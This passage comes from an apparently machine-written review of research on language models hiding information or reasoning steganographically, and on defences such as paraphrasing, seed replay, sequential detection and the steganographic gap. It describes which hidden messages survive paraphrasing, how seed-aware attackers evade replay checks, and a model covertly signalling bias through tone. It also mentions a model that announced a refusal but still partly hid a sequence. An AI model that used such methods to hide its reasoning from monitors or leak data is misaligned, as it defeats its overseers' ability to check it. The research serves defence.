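| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

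All five models did worse with hidden text than with dots. The dots carry no information about the problem, so trying to hide the reasoning must have interfered with whatever the models could do internally.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is doubtful. The model attempted 50 problems of each of three types, so at least 78 of the 128 must come from the two types of arithmetic problem. When Karpov repeated those two types with a slightly different prompt for the hidden text, the dots led by only 5 to 1. Excluding Opus, 83 of the 108 problems solved with only one method were still solved with the dots, but the two methods were nearly equal for GPT-5.4-mini.

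### Hiding a known sequence

Karpov also ran a counting task that needed no reasoning. Models received a sequence of evenly spaced numbers and had to hide it digit by digit in the first letters of their sentences. Karpov tested 34 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences but got much worse as they grew longer:

| Digits to hide | Numbers hidden correctly by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
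| 8 | 79% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 16 | 29% |
| 26 | 19% |
| 50 | 12% |

The monitor missed at least 88 percent of the answers from the three leading models that Karpov examined more closely. Newer Claude models were also more accurate than older ones. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43 percent for Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits perfectly every time. It had little to get wrong apart from the letters, because eight evenly spaced rising digits can only start at 0, 1 or 2.

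Karpov concludes that the models could encode well enough and failed because they had to reason and encode at once. The counting results support this only for short calculations. Sonnet 4.6, for example, had to add chains of 15 two- or three-digit numbers. If its 14 running totals had three digits on average, recording them all would take 42 sentences, one per digit. Even the best models got about a fifth of the numbers right when they had to hide 26 digits that the prompt supplied, so on problems this long, difficulty with encoding could explain the failure by itself.

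### Reasoning in ciphers

Reasoning in a cipher is easier in one respect, because the text doesn't have to look innocent, but it can still reduce accuracy. Karpov, Guo, Sleight and Roger tested ten models on 28 ciphers in *All Code, No Thought* (2025) and found that the models lost accuracy when reasoning in all but trivial ciphers.

The models trained by Schulz and colleagues learned encoded reasoning quickly, which seems to conflict with this, but they needed a code for only two to five states. A model that reasons in a cipher has to encode every word of an argument, and may have seen little text in that cipher during training.

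In these cipher tests, the model has only one task, and it does worse on that task. This shows that an unfamiliar notation can make reasoning worse, but the tests don't measure how the quality of a visible answer would change.

### Control over written reasoning

To hide reasoning in its chain of thought, a model also has to control how it words that text. Models have been poor at this. They often ignore instructions such as "reason in Spanish" or "number every sentence" in their chain of thought but follow them easily in their answers.

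Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, traced part of the problem to the opening words. Without special instructions, Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" 99.89 percent of the time and with "Alright" nearly all the rest. The entropy of the first word was about 0.01 bits. Instructions made suitable openings more likely, but the combined probability of those openings stayed below 0.25 percent in the tasks where the researchers measured it.

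When the researchers kept the models from starting with their two usual openings, average compliance rose from 8 to 25 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 3 to 23 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B. Adding a worked example raised it to 49 percent for Qwen and 37 percent for OLMo. The models could therefore follow many of the instructions once they no longer began with their habitual first word.

These changes mainly helped models add something to their reasoning or change its style. Leaving something out, such as a specified word, seems to be a different skill. Across twelve models, those that were better at additions and style tended to be slightly worse at omissions. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results separately, since a single average could hide a change in the skill that matters more for monitoring.

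The news site Forkast reports that scores for controlling the chain of thought rose from 16.1 percent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Following a style instruction is much easier than computing through disguised text. The models tested by Schulz and colleagues hid their steps in ordinary answers, where they could control the wording and formatting, and most still failed. Better control over the wording and formatting of a chain of thought therefore removes one obstacle to hiding reasoning there, but combining the steps remains difficult.

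### Is one forward pass too little?

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to read the previous value, compute the next, encode it and continue the visible answer in a single forward pass. They didn't design their experiments to test this hypothesis.

The packing problem fits the explanation well. The visible task doesn't determine which packing to try next, so the model has almost nothing else to do at the point where it hides a value. The opening sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration were similarly undemanding.

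If the explanation is right, the limit isn't fixed. Six of the fine-tuning runs eventually succeeded without any change to the network's size, so the models must have learned to do the work within the same network. Qwen improved suddenly after more than 9,000 steps, as one might expect if it needed several internal mechanisms to get a whole sequence right.

Spreading the work over more tokens didn't solve the problem. Some of the rules hid only one value per sentence, which left many forward passes between values, but prompted models still failed to be both accurate and covert. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the model has too much to compute at one token. Depth could still be the limit. Extra tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but a chain of dependent steps has to fit into the same number of layers unless the model writes down an intermediate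 result.

Another possibility is that models lose their place. The packings came in numbered lines, which makes it easy to match each one to its instruction. In a paragraph, the model has to count the words or sentences itself. Schulz and colleagues sometimes saw a model skip one value and shift all the later ones. But messaging also requires the model to keep its place, and the trained models did that perfectly.

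None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, which could offer a better test. According to Forkast, it uses recurrent depth, which lets a model run some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. If depth limits steganographic reasoning, such a model should be better at it, though it would also have less need to write its steps down.

### Weak training, poor codes and refusals

The models may also have failed because the researchers didn't do enough to elicit the ability. Whether reinforcement learning finds a solution often depends on luck. In McCarthy and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, only one of the three final runs learned to avoid the penalty while still answering correctly, although the model only had to replace one letter with another. When the researchers suggested a substitute in the prompt, the model learned it quickly and consistently, so finding a code was harder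 than using one.

Weak elicitation can't fully explain the results of Schulz and colleagues, who gave the models the code in most tests and thousands of correct examples in fine-tuning. Their models still learned steganographic reasoning much more slowly than messaging. Weak elicitation remains a serious possibility for the frontier models, which the researchers tested only by prompting. On the packing problem, the more capable models were the ones that succeeded. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine prompted models to solve it, and only the larger Qwen model learned from the final answer alone. Schulz and colleagues call for stronger training experiments, as does Karpov.

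The choice of code also affects performance. A convenient code can turn failure into success, as in the packing problem, while Karpov's method of one letter per sentence was slow for long calculations. Codes that the models designed themselves did no better in ordinary answers, but models may be poor at designing codes. Schulz and colleagues think there is probably no easy, inconspicuous code that works in any text, though they don't rule one out.

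Claude models refused to take part so often that Schulz and colleagues left them out of every prompted test except the packing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 failed Karpov's preliminary test because it refused and returned empty answers. In the counting task, GPT-5.2 refused about 55 percent of the time, and in six trials it announced a refusal but still hid part of the sequence.

Refusals lower the average scores, but they don't explain the main pattern. In Karpov's preliminary test, GPT-5.4 hid every digit it was given, then failed when it had to compute what to hide. The open models that Schulz and colleagues trained learned messaging and encoded reasoning easily, so they weren't refusing either.

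### What happened to the visible answers

None of the experiments on hidden reasoning scored the quality of the visible answers. Schulz and colleagues told their monitor to ignore messy reasoning, typos and wrong arithmetic. In most of the prompted tests, they asked for only one or two opening sentences and told the model that the content didn't matter. Their fine-tuning used only the part of each answer that carried hidden values. A model could therefore have become worse at the visible mathematics questions without affecting any reported result.

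Karpov scored the hidden answers and the monitor's verdicts, but not how well the models answered the cover questions. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 judge the quality of visible answers, but only in separate tests of hidden messages. In their demonstration of hidden reasoning, they measured agreement with the user instead. The coin-flip experiments had no separate visible task to score.

A model can fail at the hidden task without any sign of it in the visible text. When Qwen's encoding accuracy stalled at 69 percent, the monitor gave its answers a suspicion score of 1.0, the lowest possible. From the third step onwards, the hidden values in those answers were little better than guesses.

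For the packing problem, it is possible to calculate what the visible task should lose. GPT-5.5 had to try 24 packings of five items, and five items allow 2⁵ = 32 packings. If each try is random, the chance of finding the best packing is

1 − (31/32)²⁴ ≈ 53 percent.

A hidden bit restricts each try to one half of the packings. If the hidden bits are as random as coin flips, the best packing is in the permitted half with probability 1/2. If it is, the model picks it with probability 1/16. The chance per try is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, the same as without a hidden bit, so hiding the reasoning doesn't reduce performance on the visible task on average.

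A more careful solver would never try the same packing twice, and would find the best one 24/32 = 75 percent of the time. With hidden bits this falls to 74.7 percent, because the solver occasionally gets more than 16 tries in the same half and runs out of new packings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a monitor would need about 330,000 answers with hidden reasoning and as many without.

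## How paraphrasing and replay change capacity and quality

Detecting hidden messages by watching for a drop in the quality of a model's visible work may take hundreds of thousands of answers. A monitor can instead paraphrase each answer before the receiver sees it, or rerun the computation that produced the answer and compare the results. Paraphrasing destroys many hidden messages, but it can also make answers without hidden messages worse. Replay doesn't change the answers, but it only catches tampering with the program that runs the model.

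### Why rewording makes hiding harder

Hiding information doesn't lower quality when the sender chooses between equally good wordings. If a program rewrites every email and chooses between "Thanks" and "Cheers" itself, the receiver can no longer learn anything from the sender's choice. The sender then has to hide the information in something the program preserves, usually the content, and changing the content is more likely to make the output worse.

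Some content is arbitrary too. A story may need a name for a town, and a program that preserves the story's facts will preserve the name.

A text's entropy limits how much information it can hide. Schemes that use nearly all of that entropy are especially fragile, because changing a few words can make the rest of the hidden message unreadable. A scheme that survives rewording has to repeat the hidden information or use coarser signals, so it carries fewer bits.

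### The paraphrasing benchmark

Roger and Greenblatt, who had trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide an election year in a stock sentence, also measured how much hidden information survives rewording. Their benchmark from 2023 has four steps:

1. An encoder answers an ordinary request and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer and tries to keep its meaning.
3. A decoder tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
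4. A judge scores the answer before and after the rewriting.

The requests were 256 varied instructions and 254 mathematics problems. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the quality score was the share it preferred to a fixed reference answer. On the mathematics problems, it judged how good the working looked, and the score did not account for whether the final answer was right.

The researchers built six encoders. Two adapted the green-list watermark so that the choice of list carried the message. The other four used prompts, for example telling a model to begin with one of 16 stock introductions or to work a six-character string into its answer. The encoders could make unlimited calls to language models, which made them stronger than the researchers expected a model to be on its own. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and most of the prompted answers came from the stronger GPT-4. A paraphraser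 has to be too weak to understand the code, because a stronger one might pass the message on.

To estimate capacity, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If the message has *n* bits and arrives intact a fraction *f* of the time, the estimate is

C = *n* − *f* × log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) × log₂( (2^*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*) ).

With 16 introductions, *n* is 4. A decoder that is right half the time receives 1.05 bits per answer, and one that guesses at random, and so is right one time in 16, receives none. The formula treats every failed message as completely scrambled, so it underestimates a scheme that usually delivers most of the bits correctly.

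Before rewording, some of the encoders hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the score. After rewording, almost none carried more than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, Llama 2's answers to the same requests had an entropy of more than 600 bits per kilobyte.

Only the encoders with the lowest quality scores got more than 1 bit through. This is weak evidence that a message has to damage the content to survive. In one of these schemes, the model had to answer in JSON, which lowered the quality by itself.

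An average of 2 bits per answer can also come from occasional large leaks. By the formula, capacity is 2 bits per answer when a 30-bit message arrives intact in 8 percent of answers. A sender who kept repeating the message would soon get all 30 bits across.

### What rewording costs honest answers

Paraphrasing also worsened answers that had no hidden message. It lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8 percent on the varied instructions. On the mathematics problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between the two models. A developer who paraphrases every answer accepts this loss on all of them, even if the model rarely hides anything.

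The paraphraser removed more of the hidden information when it was given the question and told to keep only what was relevant to it. Roger and Greenblatt checked that the paraphraser, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wasn't simply answering the question itself. Its paraphrases of GPT-4's mathematics answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. They also scored higher than the reasoning GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch when given GPT-4's final answer.

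Rewording GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5 percent to the cost at 2023 prices and 50 percent to the waiting time. Rewording suits planning or mathematics better than poetry, where the exact words matter.

### Messages that survive

The hidden messages most likely to survive paraphrasing looked like names or codes. In one example, a model hid its six-character string in a story by using it as the name of a small town. Nothing marked the string as anything other than a name, so the paraphraser copied it.

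Another request asked for a password of at least ten characters, including a lower-case letter. The model gave its six-character string, which had no lower-case letter, and the paraphraser copied that too. The odd town name didn't make the story worse, but hiding the message in the password ruined the answer, and a simple check against the request would have caught the problem.

A separate check for suspicious text can penalise such strings, but senders can adapt. When the encoder tested its own answers and replaced suspicious ones with honest ones, an average of 2 bits still got through, with only a small loss of quality.

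Hidden messages are hard to stop by paraphrasing. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver each spot an *n*-bit message with probability *q*, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so each answer carries about *n* × *q* × (1 − *q*) bits on average. For a 30-bit message and a *q* of 90 percent, that is 2.7 bits. To get below 0.1 bits, both would have to spot the message more than 99.6 percent of the time.

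Code is harder to paraphrase than prose. A program may call two functions in either order, but a weak paraphraser may not understand it well enough to know that they can be swapped safely. It also cannot easily replace a large prime number or the example that a text uses to explain an idea. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices like these before the paraphraser sees them, for instance by requiring standard examples and strict coding rules. Such rules would lower capacity by removing choices, but might also rule out some good answers.

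### Paraphrased reasoning as a test

Rewording can also show whether a model depends on hidden information in its reasoning. If a model encodes intermediate results in its choice of words, rewording its chain of thought should lower its accuracy.

Rewording each paragraph before the model continues is an obvious test for hidden information, but it can confuse a model that hides nothing. Fabien Roger describes this problem in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). Asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test by 7 percent, even with no rewording.

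Roger therefore used distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. For the main experiment, Roger took 10,000 chains of thought with correct answers from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older Claude model reword them. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the wording carried useful hidden reasoning, the second copy should have done worse.

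The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on new mathematics problems. Roger also trained models to answer after an empty chain of thought or after counting from 1 to 3,000. These models did poorly, so the written reasoning was helping to solve the problems.

In the discussion below the post, Roger used this to estimate a rough upper limit on how much hidden reasoning contributes. He reasoned that rewording probably broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning, so hidden reasoning should add at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points. Visible and hidden reasoning together added more than 50 points.

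That limit implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points, which could be noise. If each score came from 1,500 independent answers and accuracy was around 80 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. The true gap could then be zero or 4 points, and a 4-point gap would raise the limit to 20.

The test could also miss hidden reasoning. One commenter pointed out that a paraphraser may translate a code instead of removing it. If it always swaps numbered lists for bulleted ones and vice versa, a signal in the choice of list survives. Anwar and colleagues add that the base model may not learn the code from a limited number of examples, in which case the original wording gives it no advantage. This is a serious possibility, since the models that Schulz and colleagues trained often needed thousands of training steps to learn hidden reasoning, even from correct examples.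 A gap would also be weak evidence of hidden reasoning, because the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step.

Anthropic has since used the test on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Accuracy was nearly identical, about 86.4 percent, after training on original and reworded reasoning, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Together, the two results make it unlikely that these models did much of their mathematics through their choice of words. They are weaker evidence about tasks where a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning. One commenter doubted that training had given Claude such an incentive in mathematics.

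### Replaying the computation

Perfectly secure steganography works because a message can replace the random numbers that a program uses to pick tokens. If the monitor knows what those numbers should have been, the message can no longer replace them undetected.

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. To detect this, the system logs the seed with every prompt and answer, and a trusted second server later checks whether the same model and seed give the same tokens.

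In the email sign-off example, the program writes "Thanks" whenever its random number is at most 0.6. If the seed gives 0.37, the honest program has to write "Thanks". An attacker who writes "Cheers" to signal a bit still produces a natural email, but replaying the program with the same seed exposes the substitution.

Numerical noise leaves a small gap in this defence. If the seed gives 0.5999, a rounding difference between two runs could move the threshold past that number, so either sign-off could appear without a hidden message. In the paper's experiments, only about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way.

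#### How much can still get out

If the check would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂|A| bits. The capacity of an answer is therefore at most

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|A_*T*|,

where *T* is the number of tokens. This holds for any hiding method, because it counts only the texts that would pass.

If two tokens are acceptable at 2 percent of positions and only one is acceptable everywhere else, the limit is 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. In the earlier tests on chat models, answers of that length could carry 336 to 799 bits.

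Rinberg and colleagues also derive a bound for a more restricted attacker, who must commit to each token before learning the next random number and whose receiver doesn't know the seed. With the same figures, the printed formula allows 0.86 bits per token, a much weaker bound than the simple limit. The formula probably contains an error, because the proof describes a channel that is random except for the 2 percent of the time when the attacker controls it, and the capacity of such a channel is only about 0.0003 bits per token.

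The researchers tested the check on answers to 500 real chat prompts from four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could get out to less than 0.5 percent of what was otherwise possible, which slows theft by more than 200 times. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

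The example seems to assume that, without the check, the attacker could fill all of the server's traffic with stolen data. An attacker whose answers have to look ordinary is already much slower. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of Llama 2's answers at about 8 percent of their raw size. The check would slow an attacker who used all of that entropy by a factor of about 15.

Replay doesn't lower the quality of honest answers, because it never changes them. It also takes less compute than generating the answers, since the second server can check every token of a finished text in one pass and only has to check a random sample of the traffic. Replay mainly requires keeping the log and running a second server that the attacker can't reach.

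An attacker who stays within the limit doesn't lower the quality either, because the honest program might have written any of the acceptable tokens at each uncertain position. Replay therefore slows the hiding of information without making the visible work worse.

#### What replay cannot catch

Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Replay compares the output with what the model would have written, so it can only detect interference from outside the model.

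Replay removes the randomness that an outside program needs to hide information, but a model that has learned a code can hide information without it. When Schulz and colleagues trained a model to record hidden values in its answers, the code became part of the model's own probabilities. Running that model again with the same seed would produce the same hidden values, so the replay check would report a match.

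### Adding up evidence from many replays

In tests reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the replay. A monitor that raised an alarm at every difference would constantly flag honest answers, while one that ignored small differences would let a patient attacker continue indefinitely.

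Their solution starts with the size of each near-tie. The program picks each token by adding a seeded random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Rounding errors can easily reverse a narrow lead but rarely a wide one. In honest answers, between 10 and 40 percent of tokens differed where the lead was narrowest, compared with less than 0.1 percent where it was widest.

The monitor asks of each answer whether it contains a mismatch with a lead above some threshold. From trusted answers, it first calculates a cautious upper limit, *q*, on how often this happens honestly. It then in effect bets that mismatches will be more frequent than that. It starts with one unit of evidence and multiplies it after each answer by

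1 + λ × (*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers.

Take a *q* of 20 percent and a λ of 2.5. A mismatch triples the evidence and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and mismatches occur 20 percent of the time, the average factor is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. If an attacker raises the rate to 60 percent, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 14 answers.

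The monitor raises an alarm when the bet has multiplied its stake by 200. Jean Ville proved that a fair or losing bet has at most a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5 percent, of ever doing this. With another 0.5 percent allowed for a bad estimate of *q*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The actual monitor runs seven such bets, each with its own threshold, and averages them.

Against attackers who didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the test raised an alarm in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near-ties, and the results then varied widely:

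| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Hidden bits per token | Runs caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 2% |

The last two models have more numerical noise, which gives an attacker more room to hide information. Both activate only some of their parts for each token, and small rounding differences may change which parts they use. With only four models, this remains a guess.

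An undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B would leak about 2,100 bits in 250 answers, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Stealing the model's weights at that rate would take an enormous amount of text.

The test raised no false alarms on honest answers. But the simulated runs all reuse the same 250 test answers for each model, so this is weaker evidence than thousands of separate runs would be. The guarantee holds only if prompts, hardware and software stay as they were during the trusted period.

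Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their test with an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. Under Rinberg and colleagues' classification, a token is dangerous if it fits the seed badly and also ranks low among the model's own choices. The alarm went off in nearly every honest run but never caught the attackers who didn't know the seed, because they used only highly ranked tokens. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed this alarm and had left each developer to decide how to combine the evidence. Their limit on capacity doesn't depend on the alarm.

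### Comparing two readers

Replay requires the honest program as a reference, but no such program exists for a model that may have learned to hide its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring a steganographic gap, which requires only the suspected receiver and a trusted reader that doesn't have the secret code.

For each reader, the gain from a text is

gain = best average score with the text − best average score without it.

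The score can be accuracy or any other measure of success on a task that the monitor chooses. The gap is the receiver's gain minus the trusted reader's gain. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

1 − (trusted reader's gain / receiver's gain),

which is 0 if both readers benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

The usefulness of hidden information matters, not its quantity. A single hidden bit that answers a yes-or-no question could raise the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, but a statistical test might need a great many texts to detect a message that small.

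#### A coin and its code words

In one experiment, three models learned to track a coin through a series of flips. The first wrote in plain language. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model then had to name the coin's final state from another model's reasoning:

| Code in the text | Code the trusted reader knows | Receiver's gain | Trusted reader's gain | Normalised gap |
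|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four words | Sun and Moon | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two words | None | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |

The trusted reader lacks two code words in each of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. A reader who already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps work out the other two from context. Counting unknown words would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what a reader can do.

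#### Other results

The normalised gap also rose smoothly from 0 to 1, as expected, when the researchers put more and more of the words in the trusted reader's text into a simple letter-substitution cipher.

The gap could vary greatly with the task. It stayed near zero when the monitor looked for the answer to a mathematics problem, because the cipher left numbers unchanged. For the same kind of text, it rose sharply when the monitor checked whether the writer had mentioned being in a test.

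The choice of trusted reader mattered too. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a secret trigger in a program. As training went on, the trained model became better than other models at extracting the trigger from the text. The gap was smaller when the trusted reader was an ordinary GPT-4.1 model than when it was a newer GPT-5 model, possibly because models from the same family can partly read each other's ciphers, or because the newer models' safety restrictions interfered. With a much weaker trusted reader, the gap could be negative, because a helpful text improved that reader's performance more.

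In the coin task, giving the trusted model more time to reason reduced the gap and let the model work out the code words more often. A small paraphraser, trained to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers, nearly closed it by making the hidden information readable to the trusted model. This paraphrasing is gentler than the 2023 benchmark's because it aims to expose a message without destroying useful content.

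A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. The training data always favoured Welsh applicants over English ones, and the model learned to convey this bias through a positive or negative tone, without naming a nationality. Any capable model could interpret the tone, so there was no positive gap. The summaries therefore weren't steganographic by this definition, although they carried the information a monitor would want to know about.

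#### Where the comparison can fail

Measuring the gap between the receiver's performance and the trusted reader's doesn't change the model's output, so it doesn't lower the quality of honest work. But the monitor needs a suitable task with known answers, and it will miss a message that the receiver uses only later. A receiver that suspects a test could also pretend not to benefit from the text, though to hide the gap it would have to guess how well the trusted reader does.

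The experiments don't yet show that the method works on well-hidden messages. Apart from the loan summaries, the texts used ciphers or code words that would make any reader suspicious. Anwar and colleagues didn't test the method on perfectly secure stegotext, which the gap should in principle expose.
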